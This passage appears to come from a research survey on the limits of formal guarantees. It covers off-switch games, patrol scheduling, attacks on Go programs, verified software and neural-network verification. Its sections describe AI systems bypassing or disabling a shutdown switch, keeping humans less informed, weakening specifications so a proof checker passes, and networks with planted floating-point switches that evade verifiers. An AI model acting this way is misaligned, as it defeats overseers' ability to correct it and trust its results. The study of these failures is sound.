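which is less than 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Rob then books without asking. With the less confident belief, the same calculation gives $18 - 26\epsilon$ against 10, and Rob keeps asking until Alice is wrong 31 per cent of the time. At the extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the AI is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only with a perfectly rational human.

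They also derive a formula for the case where the AI's belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead, and let $C$ be the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

The first term is the benefit of a human whose choices track $U$, and it grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the switch were pressed at random, for instance by lightning. The second term outweighs the first in one of the paper's examples, where a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

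A designer could try to make an AI defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the AI's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Neth's main objection is that once the human's answers can be wrong, whether the AI defers depends on its prior over human preferences, which is presumably as hard to get right as the preferences themselves. The game was attractive because an uncertain AI would defer even though nobody knows how to write those preferences down correctly. Neth also points out that an AI can value information without deferring. If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the confident Rob may listen to her answer but books the hotel whatever she says.

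The theorem also assumes that the game has a single round, that feedback takes the human no time or effort, and that the AI has no other source of information about the human's preferences. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax the first two assumptions. In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If it proposes the bad one and the human presses the switch, the AI does better by staying on and proposing the other. Letting the human also answer "wait" fixes this, because the human can then reject one action without ending the game. When feedback takes time and effort, the AI's best policy is sometimes to act without asking. Freedman and Gleave doubt that this is always bad, since a robot that asked permission before rinsing each plate would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI with other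 sources of information might disable the switch, learn the human's preferences some other way, and only then decide whether to act.

Overruling a fallible human can be the right choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an earlier result that an AI with a good model of someone's preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. Whether it does depends on how accurate its model is.

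### A wrong reward model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) adds a programming error to that model. The AI chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, the code has a sign error and the AI values the risky plan at $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so a faulty AI takes the risky plan whatever it learns about $\theta$.

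The combination of a faulty AI and $\theta = 1$ occurs 5 per cent of the time and reduces the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome has a payoff above 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch halfway through the risky plan changes nothing, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. The AI is uncertain, as Theorem 1 requires, but only about $\theta$. The true reward function is not among its hypotheses, so realizability fails and a shutdown command cannot correct the error.

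If the AI is hard-coded to obey the switch, the human can recommend the safe plan and shut down any AI that starts on the risky one, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But this works only if the AI has to pass through the point where the switch operates. If there is a detour around that point, a faulty AI takes it and the average payoff is negative again. Carey also tried giving the AI, when it shuts down, as much reward as it expected to get by continuing. This worked when the detour was slightly worse for the AI than the normal route and failed when it was slightly better.

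Another proposal had the AI test its model by predicting the human's choices for a while, and defer permanently if the predictions were poor. In Carey's counterexample, the AI's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, much as a poker abstraction would, and the AI always performs the bad one. The human keeps choosing the good one, and every prediction looks correct. If the good action is shutting down, the AI passes the test and then never shuts down.

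Gleave replied in a comment on the 2022 post that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that, to Gleave's knowledge, the game's inventors never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to the theorem, but an off switch is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong, and Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on a flawless prior and reward function. He would prefer a small shutdown module whose code could be verified separately.

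Errors in the model of the human are also hard to avoid. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that methods for inferring preferences from behaviour are highly sensitive to many plausible mistakes about how preferences lead to behaviour.

### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player information that the other lacks, but keeps the rational human and the shared payoff. In its main example, an AI has code that would delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

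| Operating system | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, a human with version 1 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a human with version 2 should agree, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs version 1 code without asking and waits only when it has version 2 code, the human's replies stay the same and the average rises to 1.75, the best possible. So an AI that shares the human's goal, facing a perfectly rational human, should sometimes bypass the switch.

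Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting for the human is optimal if the AI's observations tell it nothing useful beyond what the human already knows, and that never waiting is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's. Between these extremes, the AI can wait less when the human is given more information or when the AI is given less. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but it stops waiting on one type of code when the human sees the full number. In another example, an assistant that fixes bugs waits if there are few or some, but not if there are many. When it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only if there are few.

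Communication can have the same effect. The next table adapts one of their examples, with twelve equally likely situations. (With the printed payoffs, an AI that always waits does equally well, so the 1.5 here replaces a 1.)

| Human sees | AI sees $A_1$ | AI sees $A_2$ | AI sees $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| $B_2$ | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| $B_3$ | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| $B_4$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

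If the AI can't send messages, it should always wait. The human then agrees only after seeing $B_4$, and the payoffs of the permitted actions add up to 30. If the AI can send one of two messages, its best plan is to wait after $A_1$ or $A_2$, using the message to report which it saw, and to act without asking after $A_3$. This plan totals 39.5, compared with 39 for the best plan that always waits. With a third message, the AI can report everything it sees, and always waiting is optimal again, with a total of 41.5. Garber and colleagues can make the AI with two messages wait as rarely as they like by making $A_3$ more likely.

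Part of the explanation is that waiting is a signal. In the file example, a human who knows the AI's strategy can infer from being asked that the code is for version 2. But an AI can also wait less for a better-informed human who infers nothing from being asked, so signaling isn't the whole explanation. Giving such a human more information can even reduce the payoff, so an AI may have a reason to keep the human less informed.

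Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses the switch only when this benefits the human is still a concern, because the payoff in the game may leave out some of what the human cares about. In that case, the AI is maximising a model of the human's interests, and the switch protects against errors in that model.

### Deference by construction

Later proposals try to make an AI defer without relying on what it believes about the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the original result applies only to an AI that already tries to maximise human utility, and building such an AI is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes a press of the shutdown button.

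*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five goals in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each has a weight $\alpha_i$, and task payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$. If the AI doesn't wait, it loses $2\alpha_1$ and gains at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$. If the weights make the loss larger than the gain, the AI always waits, whatever it and the human each know and however irrational the human is. If the AI has learned its goals imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the error.

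In the file example, an AI that always waited in silence would earn 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi's AI can also send truthful messages. If it reports which version the code is for, the human can choose correctly every time, and the average is 2.

Nayebi also assumes a rational human, but he uses the assumption to show that deference is beneficial, whereas the original theorem used it to show that the AI defers. He proves that deference and benefit are logically independent, so an AI can obey perfectly and still do harm. To prove that the human benefits on average, he assumes a vigilant human, who presses the switch whenever the action looks worse than shutdown given everything they have seen and been told.

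### Airport patrols

Security agencies have used game theory against adversaries who need not behave as the model assumes. In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomised vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrol routes in its terminals. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues explain that there are never enough officers to cover everything, so adversaries can watch for patterns and exploit them.

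ARMOR schedules airport patrols by solving a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. The leader is the airport, and its strategy is a set of probabilities for where the patrols will be. The solution assumes that attackers learn these probabilities and choose the target that is best for them. It also depends on estimates of what each outcome is worth to each type of attacker, and on officers largely following the schedule, although the software let them override it.

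When an airport and an attacker value targets differently, the attacker's mistakes can hurt the airport. The airport therefore can't safely assume that the attacker is perfectly rational, as it could in a zero-sum game.

Suppose one patrol guards two terminals, and an attack succeeds only at the terminal without the patrol. The attacker gains 1 from a success at either terminal. The airport loses 10 from a successful attack at terminal 1 and 1 from a successful attack at terminal 2. The airport would rather the attacker choose terminal 2, and it only has to patrol terminal 1 just over half the time to make terminal 2 slightly more attractive.

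| Time patrol spends at terminal 1 | Expected loss from an attack on terminal 2 | Expected loss from an attack on terminal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 4 |
| 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The first row is the Stackelberg solution. An attacker who slightly misjudges the patrols, or ignores a tiny difference, may choose terminal 1 and cause ten times the predicted loss. The schedule in the last row needs no assumption about how the attacker chooses, but it nearly doubles the loss from a rational attacker.

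People often depart from the model. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate in advance mostly reasoned only one or two steps ahead, assuming that their opponent would either act at random or expect them to. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, criticise existing solvers for assuming that attackers choose the best response. They give two reasons why human attackers may not, bounded rationality and limited observation, and their algorithm, COBRA, allows for both. To allow for imprecise choices, a defender can prepare for every target that is nearly as good for the attacker as the best one. In the middle row of the table, the defender does this for differences of up to 0.2 and ends up 0.1 worse off. Limited observation needs a separate correction, because someone who has seen only a few patrols may assume that both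 terminals are equally well guarded and attack either. Other researchers later added errors in carrying out and observing the patrols.

These methods replace one model of the attacker with a broader one. Their guarantees hold if real attackers fit the broader model. Poker researchers can check this by playing thousands of hands and counting the losses, but an airport can't run a similar test.

### Self-play in Go

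In Go, a program trained against copies of itself became far stronger than any human, but that strength does not guarantee robustness. Theory gives some reason to expect robustness from self-play, since certain forms of it, such as counterfactual regret minimization in poker, provably approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But the proof for that method requires it to keep correcting the strategy at every decision in the game. Go has far too many positions for that, so programs such as KataGo combine a search through possible continuations with a neural network that generalises from the positions it has met in training. If both copies avoid some kind of position, the network gets little practice in it.

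Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to form a closed loop of stones, then surround and capture the loop. This cyclic attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions before each move, so more search during play did not remove the flaw. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

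KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that an earlier adversary, retrained against the defended network of December 2023, won 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two newer adversaries to the training data. Another retrained adversary, which used a larger, oblong loop, won 56 per cent of its games against the network of May 2024 at 65,536 visits. The win rate was lower than against the undefended program, so the training had helped and may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. A human could still easily handle the positions that defeated KataGo.

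As in the poker competitions, it was wrong to infer from KataGo's strength that it was robust. No guarantee failed, because nobody had proved that KataGo was safe against every opponent. A trained adversary, like local best response in poker, gives only a lower bound on how badly a program can lose.

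## What verified software has and has not prevented

Programmers have proved that a compiler, an operating-system kernel and several server programs meet their specifications, whereas nobody had proved that KataGo was safe. Other programmers have since tried hard to break the verified software, and their results are the best evidence of how useful such proofs are. People were already arguing about whether such proofs could be useful at all before most of that evidence existed.

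### The dispute over proofs and machines

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that a guarantee of this kind is impossible even in theory. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A deductive proof gives certainty, but only about abstract objects such as algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process. People can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
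3. So no proof by itself can guarantee what a machine will do when it runs a program.

Fetzer was criticizing Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that anyone could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and a reader objected. Barwise answered that the missing words don't settle the dispute, because "environment" can mean two things. Fetzer is right if it means the program's real surroundings, and Hoare is right if it means a mathematical model of them, though the proof is then only as useful as the model is accurate.

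Three years before Fetzer, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) located the gap elsewhere in *The Limits of Correctness*. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. Its radar had detected its own signal reflected off the rising moon. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

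A proof of correctness would probably not have prevented this alarm. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, but both are written in terms of the same model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and no step of the proof checks the model against the real world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

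A program can also meet its specification and be useless. Suppose the specification requires a program to split a number $C$ into $A$ and $B$ with $A \times B = C$. A program that always answers 1 and $C$ meets it. If the specification rules out 1, the program can still split 14 into −1 and −14.

Smith's point is more useful to engineers than Fetzer's objection, which applies equally to every program that runs. Smith gives them something to examine, the model of the program's surroundings. Barwise similarly argued that models of computers are fairly reliable, because people build computers and know how they work, but that it is far harder to model a program's users and the situations in which they use it.

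In an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers complained that Fetzer had attacked a promise of absolute certainty that their field didn't make. Fetzer replied that Hoare had made it. A later exchange, under Fetzer's *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), included some evidence for both sides. Martin, a critic of Fetzer, quoted books from 1982 and 1985 that already warned readers about faulty hardware and incomplete specifications. But he also cited a passage in which Hoare held that a proven program no longer needs testing, and he called that view folly.

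William Bevier and two colleagues replied that a physical logic gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical description that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who rejects such descriptions must reject physics too. In a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, Ladkin argued more briefly that at least one thing can be verified about a real program, because every program satisfies a specification that is true whatever happens. This is correct, but such a specification rules out nothing. Fetzer's objection still applies to any specification worth proving, because that specification rules out something a broken machine might do.

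The most useful reply treats a proof as a conditional statement about any computer $c$:

$$A(c) \Rightarrow P(c).$$

Here $A(c)$ means that the computer and its surroundings meet the stated assumptions, and $P(c)$ means that the program behaves as specified. The proof establishes that $A(c)$ implies $P(c)$. Barwise points out that $A(c)$ usually cannot be proved mathematically, so people have to support it with tests and experience, as they do whenever they apply mathematics. J Strother Moore, a verification researcher, expressed the conditional as "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer quoted that sentence in a public debate as if it were an admission of defeat. Yet Fetzer also accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and the conditional amounts to no more than that.

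Fetzer was right that a proof alone is not enough, but a proof can still be valuable. Its value depends on how many errors it removes and how often its assumptions turn out to be false, both of which people can count.

### Random programs against compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and an error in it can make a correct program misbehave. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for such errors with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program prints a number computed from the final values of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

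This works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 situations, such as a signed integer growing too large, in which a program has no defined meaning, so Csmith has to avoid them.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The two they tested most, GCC and LLVM, accounted for 281 of the bugs. At least 124 of those were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster. The most common cause was a faulty check of whether a rearrangement was safe.

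One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. CompCert also produced wrong code at first. Six of the errors were in a part of the front end, which reads the source code, that the proof didn't cover. In one case, a program checked whether −1 was at most the result of a yes-or-no test. That result is always 0 or 1, so the check should have succeeded, but it failed in the compiled program. The main developer then extended the proof to cover type conversions like the one that caused this error.

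Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the 16-bit field for that number cannot hold anything below −32,768. The proof therefore covered an instruction that no real PowerPC could carry out. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected the instruction, so nobody received a faulty program.

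Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which the proof covered. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. The version then under development was the only compiler in the study for which they found no case of it generating wrong code.

Csmith doesn't produce floating-point arithmetic, text strings or functions that call themselves, so this result covers only part of the language. Even so, all the other compilers failed on programs from the same part. Regehr, a member of the team, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the x86 processor are accurate. Comparing CompCert's output with that of other compilers is one way to test those descriptions.

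### Servers with proven protocols

The same pattern appears in three verified distributed systems where Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of those 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report bugs, whereas the verified ones were research prototypes. But Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol errors in the verified systems and found none, although such errors are common even in mature software.

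Their explanation is that verification adds redundancy. A single programming mistake is enough to make ordinary code fail, but verified code can violate a proven property only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier also hides that programming mistake.

The code around the proven part has no such protection. Nine of the 11 bugs there made servers crash or hang. One system, Verdi, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events so that it could recover from a crash. It erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data.

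One of the crashes happened in code generated from a function that had been proven correct. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a second server had to list everything the first had missed, using a function that calls itself once for each entry. The second server ran out of the memory reserved for such calls. The proof did not rule out this crash because its mathematics lets a function call itself any number of times.

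The two specification bugs show how a proof can succeed without establishing the intended property. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer discarded repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted the program. In Chapar, an example program was meant to check that if a user could see a post about a photo, the photo was there too. By mistake, it checked for the post again, in a branch that ran only when the post was there, so the check could never fail.

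A bug in one of IronFleet's scripts made it report success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, whenever the prover crashed. The script stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later one reporting the crash.

All 16 bugs were at the boundary between the verified code and everything else, in components that typically have only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for this boundary that duplicated network packets, interrupted writes to disk and gave the verifier programs it should reject. The tests found 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the protocols. A proof can therefore greatly reduce how much needs to be tested.

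### The seL4 kernel and Spectre

In 1985, Smith put the limit of verification at several hundred lines of code. By 2009, Klein, Andronick and colleagues had proved in *seL4* that an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C does what its specification requires. The kernel controls memory and keeps programs apart, so an error there can defeat every other protection.

The project publishes its assumptions in plain language. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they include the following:

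- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. A cosmic ray that changes a bit of memory would violate this.
- The kernel handles the processor's caches correctly, and they have no effect on what it does.
- No device writes directly into the kernel's memory. Some devices can bypass the processor and do this, so for the proof to hold, somebody must also verify the software that controls them.

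This list of assumptions has become shorter. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, and Csmith's results show how risky that was. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so the proof no longer relies on that assumption.

The developers still test the kernel. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) reports asking Gerwin Klein what they test for. Klein's answer included speed, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and whether the kernel's interface is what people intended. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. Testing can miss faults too, since a computer can work perfectly for years and then fail on one particular combination of inputs.

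The assumptions matter more for secrecy. The Australian research organisation NICTA (2013) presented a theorem that seL4's C code can keep information from flowing between programs that a policy separates. Its slides state that the theorem doesn't cover timing channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that use such a channel and affect most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions that would follow. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched remain in the cache, a small and fast memory. An attacker can provoke a wrong guess that makes the processor fetch from an address that depends on a secret. The attacker then times reads of memory. Data in the cache arrive sooner, so the timings reveal the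 address, and the attacker can work out the secret from it.

Spectre did not refute the seL4 theorem, because the theorem's hardware model does not include timing. Nearly five years before Spectre, the developers wrote that the model doesn't capture every channel and that the conclusion holds only for the channels it does capture. For secrecy, the model is an under-approximation, since a real attacker can observe things that it lacks, so it was wrong to shorten the theorem to "secrets don't leak". The proofs that the kernel follows its specification and prevents unauthorised changes to data don't depend on the assumption about which channels can leak secrets.

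### Proofs written by AI

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, and effort on that scale kept proofs out of ordinary software. AI systems can now do much of the work. In an early trial described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed a person to manage the work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) then argued that AI would make verification cheap enough for much more software.

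Trying to write a proof can also reveal bugs. Smith observed in 1985 that people often find mistakes this way, and the same should happen when an AI system writes the proof.

However cheap a proof becomes, it still holds only under its conditions, and a careful theorem includes them. Suppose an AI system proves that certain test programs built from a software library, each running in a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. For a test program $p$ and a size limit $n$, the claim has the form

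$$\forall x: \quad |x| \le n \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ makes no memory error on input } x.$$

As stated, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs larger than $n$, programs that use the library from several threads at once, or applications that call the library in ways that none of the test programs does. A program with no memory errors can still compute the wrong answer. Within those limits, the theorem covers every input, usually far more than anyone could test.

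Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if an AI system invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects every invalid step. This is largely right, and it is why AI can be more useful for writing proofs than for writing code that nobody checks. But the argument holds only if the checker is correct. The false proof that Lean's core accepted in July 2026 came from work with AI assistance. Fonseca and colleagues had already warned that errors in verification tools matter more when the programmer is an adversary. An AI system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts could find such an error without anyone intending it.

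Even a perfect checker can't determine whether a theorem is the one people needed. It would accept Smith's program that factors every number as 1 times itself. Smith also observed that people who fail to prove a program correct usually adjust both the program and the specification until they agree. If an AI system writes both, it can make them agree by weakening the specification, and the checker will report success.

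A formal design also doesn't protect code that nobody has verified. In 2026 the testing company Antithesis described bugs in several programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. Raft has a formal specification, and Antithesis thinks programs written without one would have had many more bugs. But the specification covers only the core of the protocol, and each programmer, human or AI, has to turn it into working code and fill in the rest. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues found similar problems where verified code meets unverified code.

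A practical way to look for weak specifications is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random conditions and statements in a program and then runs the verifier again. On three of IronFleet's functions, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find changes that switched off the handling of repeated requests and still passed verification. Each change points to something the program does but the specification doesn't require, and a person can then decide whether the specification should require it.

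## Proofs about neural networks

Software verifiers can follow the structure of a program, because a programmer wrote each function to do something in particular. A neural network has almost no such structure. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that come from training, and people can rarely tell what any one of them does. A neural-network verifier therefore treats the finished network as a mathematical function $f$. Given a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, it tries to prove that

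$$\forall x \in X: \quad f(x) \in Y.$$

The verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Robustness is a well-known property of this form. Here $X$ contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and $Y$ contains the outputs that give the image the same label as the photograph.

### Two units by hand

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The following network uses two of them to measure how far apart two sensor readings $x$ and $y$ are:

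$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose both readings lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that $f$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method computes with ranges. Since $x - y$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and so does $h_2$. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, a range too wide to prove the bound. This range is an over-approximation because it includes the case where both units output 1, which can't happen since one of them is always zero.

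Splitting the problem into cases removes the false alarm. If $x \ge y$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $f = h_1 \le 1$. If $x < y$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $f = h_2 \le 1$. This method works in principle for any ReLU network, because the network is linear once the sign of every unit's sum is fixed, but $n$ units can produce up to $2^n$ cases.

The strongest current tools delay splitting by using straight lines as bounds instead of fixed ranges. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

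$$f \le \frac{x - y + 1}{2} + \frac{y - x + 1}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the property without any cases. On larger networks these bounds are often too loose, and the tools then split the problem and compute new bounds for each part.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Much of the field developed around ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation from a Markov decision process and stored it in a large table. Other researchers then compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and recommends either no turn or a weak or strong turn to one side.

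In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that splits a ReLU unit into its two cases only when it has to, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires the network to advise a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. The same properties are now an easy benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved that the property holds for 139 combinations and found counterexamples for the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

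The table shows what the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, achieved on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

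A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU, and their benchmark excludes images that its proposers found easy to verify.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, but this result is hard to assess because the benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Its developers call it vibe-coded, which usually means that an AI system wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. Eleven teams competed in 2026,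 up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

For language models, even specifying a useful set of inputs is difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-piece texts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) adds that text has no equivalent of the small pixel changes that define manageable sets of images.

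The sentence classifiers in the table avoid this by classifying a list of 30 numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, then checks that every point in the box gets the same label. More than half the boxes failed this check. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. The check also doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box.

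### Arithmetic

Most verifiers prove their results for real numbers, but a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x/(|x|+1)$, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. Over the real numbers it never decreases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when $x$ rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

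Attackers can exploit such errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims about an ordinary trained network. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues attacked verifiers with a network that caused numerical errors in the optimisation software some of them use. Verifiers that always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and don't rely on such software, resist the second attack.

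Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that careful rounding isn't enough. It gives correct bounds on what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network can output something else. Szász and colleagues planted a unit in a network that works as a switch. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after $2^{24}$ that the computer can store is $2^{24} + 2$, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ has no effect. The sum

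$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The researchers built this switch into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network read 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version did the reverse.

Other switches respond to the order of addition, which varies with the software and hardware. Let $\omega$ be the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect, and consider

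$$\underbrace{1 + 1 + \dots + 1}_{512} + \omega - \omega.$$

If the computer starts with $\omega$, each 1 is rounded away and the result is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right gets exactly 512 without rounding, so it wrongly concludes that the switch can never be at 0.

Szász and colleagues built three order switches, each harder for verifiers to detect than the last, and ran them in all eight combinations of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. With the switch that was easiest to detect, the network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor classified 0.11 per cent of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time, and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten at once. They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations.

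| Switch | Settings in which it changed the answers | Verifier configurations that failed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Any with the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

No setting triggered the hardest switch, so that row shows a gap in the proofs but not a working attack. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still detect it, because it is very hard to know every order that a complex system might use. They also prove that the underlying methods give no guarantee against such switches, and attribute the successes with the harder one to luck.

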